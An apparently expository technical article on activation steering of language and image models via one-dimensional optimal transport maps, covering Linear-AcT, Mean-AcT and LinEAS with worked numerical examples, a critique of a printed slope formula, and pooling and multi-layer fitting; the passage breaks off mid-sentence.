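# Optimal transport maps for steering the activations of language and image models

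## Activations, steering and optimal transport

Activation steering changes what a generative model produces by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. A developer might use it to make a language model less likely to write insults, or to make an image generator's pictures look more like watercolors. It needs no retraining, and a few hundred example sentences are often enough to work out the edit. Most steering methods add the same vector to the activations for every input. Newer methods instead fit a function that maps the activations typical of one kind of text or image to those typical of another. The function comes from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that studies how to move a quantity from one arrangement to another with the least total movement.

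### Layers, units and activations

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer combines the vector at each position with information from earlier positions to produce a new vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

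An activation is any number that a model computes while processing an input, and a unit is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. A unit therefore has a separate activation at every token of every text. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) introduced the Activation Transport (AcT) framework in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*. One of their test models was Gemma2-2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. They edited the outputs of 52 of its normalization layers, each with 2,304 units, for a total of nearly 120,000 units.

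A sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty activations for each unit. To keep the data manageable, steering methods usually pool them into one number, most often the mean. Five hundred toxic sentences and five hundred harmless ones then give two sets of five hundred numbers per unit. If the aim is to reduce toxicity, the numbers from the toxic sentences are a sample from the unit's source distribution, and those from the harmless sentences are a sample from its target distribution.

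A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and runs a network repeatedly, removing some noise at each step until an image that fits the prompt remains. This network also has layers and units, but its activations are at positions in the image instead of at tokens.

### Steering with a difference of means

The standard recipe for steering takes three lines of arithmetic. Average each unit's activations over the source texts to get m_a, average them over the target texts to get m_b, and subtract. While the model generates text, replace each activation a by

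a + α(m_b − m_a),

where the additive strength α is a multiplier that the user chooses. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a common version, Contrastive Activation Addition, which collects the activations at the last token of each input. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept such as truthfulness as a direction in activation space. Why steering works is still not well understood.

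The difference of means is the same for every input, so an activation that already sits at a typical target value gets the same push as one at the far end of the source distribution. Rodríguez and colleagues worry that such a push can carry activations to values the model never produced in training. The later layers were trained on the usual values and may not behave sensibly outside them. *Why Steering Works* (2026) turns this worry into a model of steering in which natural activations lie near a curved surface, or manifold, and adding a vector moves them along a straight line. The paper assumes that the rest of the network decodes activations less reliably the further they get from the surface, so support for that claim has to come from elsewhere.

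Some of the best support comes from an experiment on days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activation vectors for each correct answer and found that the seven averages form a loop in calendar order. They then moved the model's activations from one day's average to another's in fifty steps, either around the loop or straight across it. The model's probability passed from day to day in order around the loop, but jumped between days that are not neighbors on the straight path. In some of the tasks, unrelated tokens became more likely near the midpoint of the straight path than any single answer of the right type.

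This is good evidence that a straight path can cross regions where the model behaves oddly. But both paths end at the same natural average, so the problem occurs only when activations are moved part of the way. Weekdays also have a known circular order, unlike concepts such as toxicity.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) gives limited further support for this. It proves that an activation vector steered by a difference of means almost surely matches no vector that any prompt produces. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one. But the theorem counts even a tiny difference as a mismatch, so it leaves open whether steered activations are far enough away to cause harm. In tests on three small models, Mishra and colleagues found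 a clear gap between steered activations and those of any candidate token, although the nearest candidates mostly reproduced the original prompt.

### Moving one distribution onto another

Optimal transport began with a problem about moving earth that the French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed in 1781. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, illustrate it with a worker who has to shovel a pile of sand into a new pile of a prescribed shape with the least total effort. In the modern theory, the sand is probability, and the problem is to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total effort.

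A transport map is a function T that moves each source value x to T(x) so that the moved values follow the target distribution. Usually many functions do this, and the optimal map is the one with the smallest average cost. The most common cost is the squared distance, which is (x − T(x))² for single numbers. With this cost, the square root of the smallest average is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions (strictly the 2-Wasserstein distance, since other powers give other versions). It is zero only when the distributions are identical.

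A map has to send all the probability at one point to a single destination. Three equally weighted points can therefore never map onto four. The general definition gets around this by allowing a coupling, a plan that may split the probability at a source point among several targets:

W₂(μ, ν)² = the minimum, over all couplings of μ and ν, of the average of ‖x − y‖².

Here μ is the source distribution, ν is the target distribution, and x and y are the two ends of each move.

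*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) says that steering should move activations from one distribution to the other while disturbing the model's unrelated reasoning as little as possible. Minimizing the transport cost is one way to make this goal precise, but it is only a proxy, because two changes with the same squared distance can have very different effects on the model's output.

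Finding the best map can also be hard. Peyré and Cuturi point out that with 70 points on each side, there are already more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways to pair them up. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but a few hundred samples still give little information about the shape of a distribution in thousands of dimensions. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore fit a separate one-dimensional map for each unit.

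### The one-dimensional case

On the number line, sorting both sets of values and pairing them in order solves the problem. Suppose a unit has source activations 1, 2, 4 and 5 and target activations 4, 6, 10 and 12, which can be paired in 24 ways. Pairing them in order, from smallest to largest, gives moves of 3, 4, 6 and 7, whose squares add up to 110. Pairing 1 with 6 and 2 with 4 instead raises the total to 114, and reversing the whole order raises it to 190.

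Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, gives a short proof that sorted pairing always wins. Take two source values x < x′ and two targets y < y′. For squared distance, the crossed pairing costs more than the ordered one by

2(x′ − x)(y′ − y),

which is always positive. (In the example it is 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, the difference between 114 and 110.) Any pairing that is out of order contains a crossed pair, and uncrossing it saves money. Repeat until no crossed pairs are left, and the result is the sorted pairing. The same holds for every strictly convex cost of the difference x − y. If the samples differ in size, some values have to split their weight, but the work stays light: once both lists are in order, it takes about as many steps as there are values, according to *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025).

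For whole distributions, rank plays the part of position in the sorted list. The cumulative distribution function F of the source gives the share of source values at or below a. The quantile function Q of the target does the reverse job, turning a share into the target value that has this share at or below it. The optimal map is one followed by the other:

T(a) = Q(F(a)).

The table shows the result of applying this to the four numbers, next to the result of shifting them all by the difference of means, 8 − 3 = 5.

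| Source value a | Share at or below a, F(a) | Optimal destination, Q(F(a)) | Shifted value, a + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 2/4 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 3/4 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 4/4 | 12 | 10 |

The shifted values have the right mean but are too close together. The same mismatch causes a bigger problem in the opposite direction. Shifting 4, 6, 10 and 12 down by 5 gives −1, 1, 5 and 7. The values should end up between 1 and 5, so −1 and 7 are out of range, which illustrates the worry about unfamiliar activations.

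The optimal map has a simple formula when both distributions are Gaussian, that is, bell-shaped. Two values then have the same rank exactly when they lie the same number of standard deviations from their means. With σ_a and σ_b for the source and target standard deviations,

T(a) = m_b + (σ_b/σ_a)(a − m_a).

The target values in the example are twice as spread out as the source values, so the formula gives T(a) = 8 + 2(a − 3) = 2a + 2. This reproduces all four optimal destinations because the pairs of source and target values lie on a straight line, which is only roughly true of real activations.

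If the two spreads are equal, the ratio σ_b/σ_a is 1 and the map becomes

T(a) = a + (m_b − m_a),

which is ordinary additive steering with α = 1. So the old recipe is already optimal transport, provided that the two distributions are Gaussians that differ only in their means. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, make the same point for whole activation vectors and consider the condition too restrictive, since activations for one concept can form several clusters. Even for single units it often fails: Rodríguez and colleagues compared toxic with non-toxic sentences in Gemma2-2B and found different spreads. Their Mean-AcT keeps the pure shift, while their Linear-AcT also rescales each unit.

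A formula in Peyré and Cuturi splits the squared Wasserstein distance into the squared difference of the means plus the squared distance that remains after centering both distributions at zero. In the example, the total is 27.5, of which the means account for 25. A shift removes that 25 and leaves 2.5, which comes from the spreads and is the most that rescaling can remove. When the distance remaining after centering is small, a more elaborate map can improve little on a shift.

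### Measuring steered text

A steered model has to show the intended behavior and still work as a language model. The usual test for toxicity uses RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that language models tend to continue with toxic text. Rodríguez and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these prompts, had the model continue each one, and measured the percentage of continuations that a classifier built on the language model RoBERTa labeled toxic. For unsteered Gemma2-2B, this was 4.17%, or about 42 continuations in a thousand, so small differences between methods can easily be noise.

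They also used a second language model, Llama3-8B-instruct, as a judge by asking it whether each text was toxic. The judge labeled 13.42% of the unsteered output toxic, more than three times the classifier's figure. Either measure can be used to compare output before and after steering, but scores from one shouldn't be compared with scores from the other. Judges are also useful where no ready-made classifier exists, for instance to check whether a text mentions a given concept.

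Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Steering studies use it in two ways:

- The steered model scores a fixed set of ordinary text, such as 20,000 Wikipedia sentences. A rise means that steering has damaged its ability to predict normal language. Unsteered Gemma2-2B starts at 13.98 and Llama3-8B at 9.06.
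- A separate model, such as Mistral-7B, scores the text that the steered model writes. A rise suggests that the writing has become less fluent. Low values are no proof of quality, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. In the common 5-shot version, the prompt gives five solved examples before each question. Unsteered Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B score 53.1% and 65.3% on this version. A drop after steering means the edit has harmed knowledge or reasoning unrelated to its purpose. But each answer is a single letter, so MMLU can miss damage that builds up over a long passage.

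## Fitting a shift and a scale for each unit

The exact one-dimensional map, T(a) = Q(F(a)), needs two whole curves per unit, which is a lot to estimate and store for every unit of a model. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore replace it with a straight line,

T(a) = ωa + β,

in which the slope ω stretches or shrinks the unit's values and the intercept β shifts them. Linear-AcT fits both numbers to the data, while Mean-AcT fixes ω at 1, which makes β the difference of means.

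A straight line is also quick to apply, as Rodríguez and colleagues point out in a summary on Apple's website, and it is hard to overfit. Overfitting matters here because each map receives activations that earlier maps have already changed, so errors can build up from layer to layer.

### Fitting the line

Linear-AcT treats every unit in the same way:

1. Run the source and target sentences through the model and record the unit's activation at every token.
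2. Average the activations over the tokens of each sentence, which leaves one number per sentence.
3. Sort the source numbers into a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and the target numbers into b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ.
4. Pair the two lists in order and find the ω and β that minimize the sum of (bᵢ − ωaᵢ − β)² over all pairs.
5. Store ω and β and discard the samples.

Sorting solves the optimal transport problem for each unit, because pairing activations by rank minimizes the total distance between paired values. An ordinary linear regression then fits a line to the pairs. The toxic and harmless sentences don't have to match. Each toxic sentence is paired with the harmless sentence whose activation has the same rank, so its partner can change from one unit to the next.

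The lists can also differ in length. Dixon and colleagues give a general version in which each value covers a stretch of the ranking, and each pair of values is weighted in the regression by how much their stretches overlap. They use it to give some sentences more weight than others.

The formula for the slope takes two steps. Setting the derivative of the squared error with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line always sends the source mean to the target mean. Now write ãᵢ = aᵢ − m_a and b̃ᵢ = bᵢ − m_b for the centered values. The squared error becomes

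Σb̃ᵢ² − 2ωΣãᵢb̃ᵢ + ω²Σãᵢ²,

which is smallest at

ω = Σãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σãᵢ².

Suppose a unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four source sentences, and 1, 2, 4 and 5 on four target sentences. The means are 2 and 3.

| Source a | Target b | a − 2 | b − 3 | Product | (a − 2)² | Line, ωa + β | Shift, a + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 4 | 4 | 1.43 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2.21 | 2 |
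| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 5.36 | 6 |

The products add up to 11 and the squares to 14, so ω = 11/14 ≈ 0.79 and β = 3 − 2 × 11/14 ≈ 1.43. The line's squared errors add up to 1.36, compared with 2 for the pure shift. Most of the remaining error comes from the third pair, where the target is 4 and both maps give 3.

A shift is a line with a slope of 1, so the best line fits the samples at least as well as any shift, but a closer fit doesn't guarantee better steering. On toxic text in Gemma2-2B, for example, Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT had almost equal results.

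### The slope and the ratio of spreads

For two Gaussian distributions, the slope of the exact optimal map is the ratio of spreads, σ_b/σ_a. Rodríguez and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with the slope of Linear-AcT, but the two are closely related. Let r be the correlation between the sorted lists,

r = Σãᵢb̃ᵢ / √(Σãᵢ² Σb̃ᵢ²).

Multiplying r by σ_b/σ_a = √(Σb̃ᵢ² / Σãᵢ²) cancels the target's sum of squares and leaves

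ω = r × σ_b/σ_a.

A correlation is never greater than 1, so ω never exceeds the Gaussian ratio. ω can't be negative either, because both lists rise together. In the example, the Gaussian ratio is 0.85 and the correlation is 0.93, so ω is their product, 0.79.

Linear-AcT gives the moved values a standard deviation of ωσ_a = rσ_b, which is slightly smaller than the target's unless the sorted pairs lie exactly on a line. In the example, the Gaussian slope would match the target's spread exactly but raise the squared error from 1.36 to 1.41. The two slopes are close when the source and target have similar shapes, because r is then close to 1.

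Since ω isn't negative, the line keeps the source values in order, so the sorted pairing still gives the smallest total squared distance after the move. The squared error divided by n is therefore the squared Wasserstein distance between the moved sample and the target sample. Linear-AcT uses the line with nonnegative ω that minimizes this distance. In the example, the minimum is 0.34, compared with 0.5 under a pure shift.

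The error of a straight-line map depends on the shapes of the two distributions. A source with one peak and a target with two, for instance, would need a curved map. Rodríguez and colleagues report that activations in current models mostly have a single peak. They also plot five units of Gemma2-2B, chosen because their error after fitting was large relative to the distance between the two distributions and their spread. Even in these units, the moved toxic activations overlap well with the non-toxic ones. The overlap is weaker in their plots for ITI-C, which only shifts activations, but four of the five units are different, so the plots are not a direct comparison of the methods.

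### An error in the printed formula

In the preprint versions that Rodríguez and colleagues posted in October and November 2024, the denominator is the sum of the squared target values, Σb̃ᵢ², instead of the squared source values. The version published at the ICLR 2025 conference uses the source values.

The preprints define ω and β as the values that minimize the squared error, as the conference version does, but their printed formula contradicts this definition. It gives the slope for predicting source values from target values, instead of target values from source values. In the example, it yields 11/10, which stretches values that should be shrunk. The squared error is then 2.74, worse than that of a plain shift. The printed slope gets further from the correct one as the difference in spread grows. If the target values were exactly twice as spread out as the source values, the correct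 slope would be 2 and the printed one 1/2.

The released code probably uses the correct version. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Linear-AcT as a baseline in *Beyond Steering Vector*. They describe the fit as one-dimensional optimal transport followed by a linear regression for each unit, and state that this matches the official code. The slope in a regression of target on source has the source values in its denominator, as the correct formula does. The plots of moved activations also support this, because the inverted slope would spoil the overlap wherever the source and target spreads differ. Dixon and colleagues also divide by the variance of the source. Anyone implementing the method from the preprint would need to correct the formula first.

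### Moving part of the way

A user may want only some of the effect, such as a picture that looks slightly like a watercolor. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore add a transport strength λ between 0 and 1:

T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a).

At λ = 0 the activation stays where it is, at λ = 1 it moves all the way to its mapped value, and at λ = 0.5 it moves halfway. The idea comes from the mathematician Robert McCann, who used it in 1997 to define distributions that lie between two others. If the source and target are both Gaussian, moving every value halfway produces a Gaussian whose mean and standard deviation are halfway between theirs, whereas an equal mixture of the two can have two separate peaks.

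The size of the change depends on the activation's starting value. In the worked example at full strength, a value of 0 moves up by 1.43 and a value of 5 by only 0.36. A value of 6.67 doesn't move, and higher values move down. A pure shift would add 1 to every value.

For Mean-AcT the formula simplifies to

a + λ(m_b − m_a),

which is ordinary additive steering with α = λ. The two differ only in convention, as a user of additive steering may choose any α, while λ = 1 marks the point at which the source mean reaches the target mean. Nothing in the formula prevents a λ above 1, and Rodríguez and colleagues try such values too.

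With Linear-AcT, though, raising λ above 1 strengthens the push and also changes the overall slope, which is 1 + λ(ω − 1). If ω is below 1, the slope falls as λ grows. In the example, it reaches zero at λ ≈ 4.67, where the map sends every activation to 6.67. At larger λ, the map reverses the order of the values.

### Earlier methods as affine maps

A map that only scales and shifts is called affine. Rodríguez and colleagues rewrite eight earlier steering methods in this form and present many of them as special cases of Linear-AcT. The table uses α for an unbounded multiplier.

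| Method | New value of activation a | Source of the constants | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det-zero | m_b | target mean | maximum |
| AurA | (1 − G)a | G, how well the unit alone separates the two sets | maximum |
| ActAdd | a + α(a⁺ − a⁻) | one pair of contrasting prompts | last token |
| RePE | a + α(a⁺(x) − a⁻(x)) | a pair of prompts built from the current input x | last token |
| EAST | a + αβ, with β ≈ m_b | approximately the target mean | last token |
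| CAA | a + α(m_b − m_a) | difference of means | last token |
| ITI-M | a + α(m_b − m_a) | difference of means | last token |
| ITI-C | a + αv | v, the unit's entry in a direction learned by a linear classifier | last token |
| Mean-AcT | a + λ(m_b − m_a) | difference of means | mean |
| Linear-AcT | (1 − λ)a + λ(ωa + β) | regression on sorted values | mean |

Every row can be written as a scale and a shift, if RePE's constants may depend on the input. Almost any simple edit of a single number can be written this way, so Linear-AcT generalizes the earlier methods only in a weak sense. Linear-AcT is a rule for choosing the scale and shift from data, and an earlier method is a special case of it only if its rule gives the same constants under some reasonable assumption.

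CAA and ITI-M pass this test because their shift is the optimal map between Gaussians with equal spreads. ActAdd comes close, since its vector is the difference of means with only one sentence on each side. But a single pair gives no information about the slope and only a very noisy estimate of the shift.

ActAdd can also record activations before one layer and add them before another, which a transport map for one unit cannot do. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), which introduced the method, includes tests on the language model GPT-2-XL that add activations from early layers before layer 20. Activations from layer 2 had a much larger effect than those from layer 0, but a smaller one than the normal steering vector. This kind of edit adds numbers from one distribution to activations from another, so it doesn't carry a unit's source distribution to its own target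 distribution.

Det-zero replaces the activation with the target mean, which is the same as setting the slope to zero. Regression on sorted values gives that slope only when all the target values are identical. When they vary, Det-zero matches their mean but removes all variation around it.

AurA is further from transport because it isn't fitted to match the target. The better a unit separates toxic from non-toxic sentences, the smaller the factor AurA multiplies its activation by. If a unit is always near 10 on toxic sentences and near 8 on non-toxic ones, it separates them perfectly, so AurA multiplies its activation by zero, whereas a transport map would lower it from 10 to about 8.

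ITI-C uses both sets of sentences, but its classifier fits the weights of all its input units together. If two units carry the same information, the classifier can give one of them a weight near zero, even when both have a large difference of means. Fitting each unit separately would not reproduce this. The classifier's direction generally agrees with the difference of means only under further assumptions, such as that the units vary equally and independently within each set.

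The unifying claim therefore holds for the difference-of-means methods, but it is mostly a matter of notation for Det-zero, AurA and ITI-C. This matters for interpreting the experiments because Rodríguez and colleagues report results for Mean-AcT in place of CAA and ITI-M. Mean-AcT adds the same kind of vector, but it averages over tokens, while the older methods use only the last token. It also edits many layers without searching for the best one. A comparison with Mean-AcT tests the value of rescaling, but it gives less evidence about how the original CAA would have performed.

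### Averages and single tokens

Linear-AcT fits its line to activations averaged over each sentence, then applies it to every token separately. The image version averages over positions in the picture and applies the line to each position. This looks like a serious mismatch, since a single token's activation can be far from any average.

An affine map avoids part of the problem, because averaging and then mapping gives the same result as mapping and then averaging. Suppose a sentence has three tokens with activations −4, 2 and 8, whose mean is 2. The line from the worked example sends them to −1.71, 3 and 7.71, whose mean is 3, and it also sends 2 to 3. A curved map generally lacks this property.

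But the slope also changes the differences between tokens within a sentence. Here, the gap between the lowest and highest token shrinks from 12 to 9.43. The slope was fitted only to sentence averages, which provide no evidence about whether differences within a sentence should shrink. One advantage of Mean-AcT is that its pure shift preserves these differences.

The mismatch matters more when the map changes only activations within the range of the source averages, which is the default for removing a behavior. Averages vary less than single tokens. If the tokens of a twenty-token sentence were independent, the standard deviation of their average activation would be about 22% of a single token's. Correlation between tokens makes this difference smaller, but many activations may still fall outside the range and stay unchanged. With a range of 0 to 5, only the middle token in the example moves,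 and the average of the three becomes 2.33 instead of 3.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested four kinds of pooling on Gemma2-2B, each with Linear-AcT at full strength.

| Pooling | Toxic continuations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 4.17% | 53.1 |
| Minimum | 0.77% | 45.9 |
| Maximum | 1.80% | 47.0 |
| Last token | 0.47% | 48.5 |
| Mean | 0.70% | 51.9 |

Using the last token gave the least toxic text but lowered MMLU by 4.6 points, while mean pooling lowered it by only 1.2. The difference in toxicity is about two continuations in a thousand, little more than the noise between experiments, since the main toxicity test gave 0.56% with mean pooling. The MMLU difference is far larger than the reported variation, which is at most about a quarter of a point. Mean pooling therefore looks like the better choice here, though the evidence comes from one small model and one task.

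This is probably because the other three rules fit the line to unusual activations. The last token of a sentence is often a full stop, and the minimum and maximum are extremes by definition. The fitted line is then applied to ordinary tokens as well. The mean at least lies somewhere in the middle of the activations that the map will transform.

The obvious remedy would be to fit the line to single tokens, but the test did not include this. Rodríguez and colleagues pool because there can easily be too many values to store otherwise. For a thousand sentences of twenty tokens, the activations of the edited units in Gemma2-2B would take up almost 10 GB without pooling and about 0.5 GB with it. Storing 10 GB is inconvenient but feasible, though longer texts or larger models would need much more.

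CHaRS, a related method that uses clusters, provides some evidence on token-level fitting. By default, it fits its map to each text's mean activation. *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a study of steering in models with compressed weights, also tried a version fitted to individual tokens, with 32 clusters instead of 4. The push then depended strongly on the token, but toxic tokens were not pushed much harder than others. The two versions differ in several settings besides pooling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pooling. It does suggest that fitting to tokens isn't enough to direct the edit at the words that make a text toxic.

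Dixon and colleagues object to averages for a different reason. They argue that a few tokens dominate an average, so a map may pick up particular words instead of the broader theme. Their method still averages over tokens but changes how much each sentence counts. This addresses the choice of examples but not the mismatch between averages and tokens.

### Storage and speed

Linear-AcT stores two numbers for each unit. At four bytes per number, these take up 0.91 MB for the nearly 120,000 edited units of Gemma2-2B, according to Rodríguez and colleagues. The model's weights take up several gigabytes. Limiting the map to a range adds a lower and an upper bound for each unit, which doubles the storage to about 1.8 MB.

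If λ is fixed in advance, the map can disappear into the model's weights. At strength λ it is still a straight line:

T(a, λ) = ω̃a + λβ, with ω̃ = 1 + λ(ω − 1).

Suppose that the step just before it computes a = γx + δ from its input x. Substituting one formula into the other gives

ω̃γx + (ω̃δ + λβ),

which has the same form as the original step. The developer can replace γ with ω̃γ and δ with ω̃δ + λβ, and the model then runs exactly as fast as before. For the worked example at full strength, a step that computed 2x + 1 would now compute about 1.57x + 2.21. When the preceding step is a matrix multiplication, the same change applies to each row of the matrix.

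The step needs a constant term δ to absorb the shift. The normalization layers of Gemma 2 multiply each unit by a stored weight but add no constant. The slope can go into that weight, but the shift needs an extra vector, which adds a tiny overhead.

A map limited to a range can't be folded into γ and δ, because no single straight line can reproduce it. In the worked example, with a range of 0 to 5, activations of 0 and 5 move to 1.43 and 5.36, while activations of −1 and 6 stay the same. The model has to compare each activation with the bounds as it runs and apply the line only to those within the range. Rodríguez and colleagues limit the range by default when they remove a behavior, so their claim of no overhead doesn't cover their standard setup for reducing toxicity.

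Running the map separately still adds little computation. Two comparisons, a multiplication and an addition for each of 120,000 units come to about half a million operations per token. A model with two billion parameters already uses roughly four billion operations per token, so the increase is around one part in ten thousand. Keeping the map separate also lets a user change λ between requests, whereas a folded map would require changing the weights again.

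## Fitting maps across many layers

A map at one layer changes the activations that every later layer receives. Suppose a unit has a mean of 2 on source text and 3 on target text, and the next layer passes its value on unchanged. If a developer fits a shift at both layers using the unsteered model, each shift adds 1 and the source mean ends up at 4 instead of 3. Something like this can happen in a transformer, because each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers receive.

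### One layer at a time

Rodríguez and colleagues handle this by fitting AcT's maps one layer at a time, from first to last. After fitting the maps for one layer, they switch them on, run the sentences through the model again, and fit the next layer's maps to the new activations. In the example, the second shift should then be zero, because the first has already moved the source mean to 3.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared this sequential fitting with simultaneous fitting, which fits every map to activations from the unsteered model, on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. On Gemma2-2B, 0.65% of continuations were toxic after simultaneous fitting and 0.56% after sequential fitting. The difference is about one continuation in a thousand and lies within the error bars. They conclude that sequential fitting is more effective, but this difference is too small to settle the question. Both versions had already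 removed most of the toxicity, so neither could do much better than the other.

The formula that they print for sequential fitting suggests another possible reason for the small difference. Write C for the source samples at layer ℓ, D for the target samples, T for the maps just fitted and f for the part of the model that leads to the next edited layer. The samples for the next layer are

C′ = f(T(C)) and D′ = f(T(D)).

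The target samples therefore pass through the maps as well. In the example, the first shift raises the source mean from 2 to 3 but also raises the target mean from 3 to 4. The gap is still 1, so the second map adds another 1, the same amount as with simultaneous fitting. The same happens whenever f is linear and the maps are pure shifts. With Linear-AcT, the first map multiplies the gap by its slope ω, so a slope of 0.79 would leave 79% of the gap for the second map to close. Real layers are not linear, so the two procedures won't agree exactly, but they may differ less than the description suggests.

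One argument for the printed rule is that a steered model applies its maps to harmless text too, and D′ describes how it processes that text. But if the aim is to reproduce the original model's activations on target text, the target samples should stay unchanged. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes AcT as recomputing all activation distributions after each map, which agrees with the printed formula. Anyone reproducing AcT should check which rule the code follows, since the two can give very different maps.

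### Training all layers together

Even with untouched targets, sequential fitting chooses each map without regard to the layers after it. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues propose LinEAS, which trains all the maps together. Each map still has one scale ω and one shift β per unit, as in Linear-AcT, and the model's weights stay fixed.

LinEAS runs the source sentences through the model with all maps switched on and records each unit's activation just after its map. It runs the target sentences through the original model. For each unit, it then sorts the n steered source values ξ and the n target values η, pairs them in order and computes the squared Wasserstein distance

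W₂² = (1/n) Σ (ξ₍ᵢ₎ − η₍ᵢ₎)²,

where (i) marks the i-th smallest value. The loss is the sum of these distances over all units of all edited layers. According to Dixon and colleagues, LinEAS averages activations over the tokens of each sentence first, as AcT does.

The sort has to run over the samples, separately for each unit. The preprint puts samples in rows and units in columns but describes a sort along the feature axis, which would mix up the units within each sample. Its distance formula compares one column at a time, so the description of the sort must be a mistake.

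Linear-AcT minimizes the same distance for each unit separately. With one edited layer, the two methods would therefore have the same best solution, except in unusual cases where a negative slope fits better. They can differ with several layers because a slightly worse fit at one layer may allow a much better fit at the next.

In the worked example from the previous section, a unit had source values 0, 1, 2 and 5 and target values 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the best line sent the source values to 1.43, 2.21, 3.00 and 5.36. Suppose the next layer computes 3 × max(0, a − 3), which is zero when a is 3 or less.

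| | Best line at the first layer | Same line, raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the first layer | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Values reaching the second map | 0, 0, 0, 7.07 | 0, 0, 1.5, 8.57 |
| Target values at the second layer | 0, 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 3, 6 |
| Distance after the best second line | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Total | 1.84 | 1.28 |

The best first line leaves the third value exactly at the threshold, so the next layer turns it into zero. No second line can then separate it from the first two values. Raising the first line by 0.5 makes the first layer's fit worse but puts the third value above the threshold, and the total falls by almost a third. Sequential fitting can't make this change because it fixes the first map before fitting the second.

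LinEAS looks for such trades by gradient descent. The derivative of a unit's distance with respect to one of its steered values is

(2/n)(ξ₍ᵢ₎ − η₍ᵢ₎),

so each step moves the value towards its current partner. Backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks, carries the later layers' errors back to the earlier maps as well. The order of the values can change as the maps change, so LinEAS sorts again at every step. Considering only its own layer's distance, the shift in the example starts with a gradient of 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises β from 0 to 0.2.

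In the toxicity experiments, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues used 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences and trained for 1,000 steps. They started with a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it along a cosine curve. The target activations never change, so the program can compute them once and store them. It must recompute the source activations at each step with a new pass through the steered model.

On Qwen-7B, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model's general abilities, probably because the maps had overfitted the 32 sentences. The loss does not directly reward fluent text or correct answers. Matching activation distributions is a proxy for both, and a close match on a few sentences may not carry over to others.

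Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues blame layer-by-layer fitting for the poor generalization of earlier methods. In their tests, LinEAS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on three of four models, but the methods differed in where they were applied as well as in how they were trained. They used each method on the type of layer where it worked best, which was normalization layers for LinEAS and the output projections of the attention blocks for Linear-AcT. On Gemma2-2B, this gave LinEAS twice as many parameters. Dixon and colleagues later applied both methods at the same points in each model. On Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS gave lower toxicity on every measure, but the toxicity results on Gemma-2-2B were mixed, and Linear-AcT improved truthfulness more on both models. Joint training probably helps with some models and tasks but not others.

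### Leaving most units alone

A joint loss also makes it possible to ask which edits are worth making. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues add a penalty for every departure from the identity map, which has ω = 1 and β = 0. The penalty, called a sparse group lasso, has two parts:

R₁ = Σ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₁ + ‖β_ℓ‖₁)

R_G = Σ √d_ℓ (‖ω_ℓ − 1‖₂ + ‖β_ℓ‖₂).

Both sums run over the edited layers. At layer ℓ, ω_ℓ and β_ℓ are the vectors of scales and shifts, and d_ℓ is the number of units. The 1-norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and the 2-norm ‖·‖₂ is the vector's ordinary length. The full loss is the sum of distances plus γ(c₁R₁ + c_G R_G), where γ sets the overall strength of the penalty and c₁ and c_G set the relative weights of its two parts.

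R₁ switches off individual scales and shifts. Its absolute value pulls a parameter towards zero with the same force however small the parameter gets, so a weakly useful edit goes all the way to zero, whereas a squared penalty would only shrink it. R_G does the same to a layer's whole vector of scales or shifts, and the factor √d_ℓ keeps the penalty's strength comparable between wide and narrow layers. Because scales and shifts are separate groups, a layer can lose all its rescaling and keep its shifts.

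Ordinary gradient steps rarely land exactly on zero. LinEAS therefore follows each one with a proximal step, which applies the penalty directly to the new parameters:

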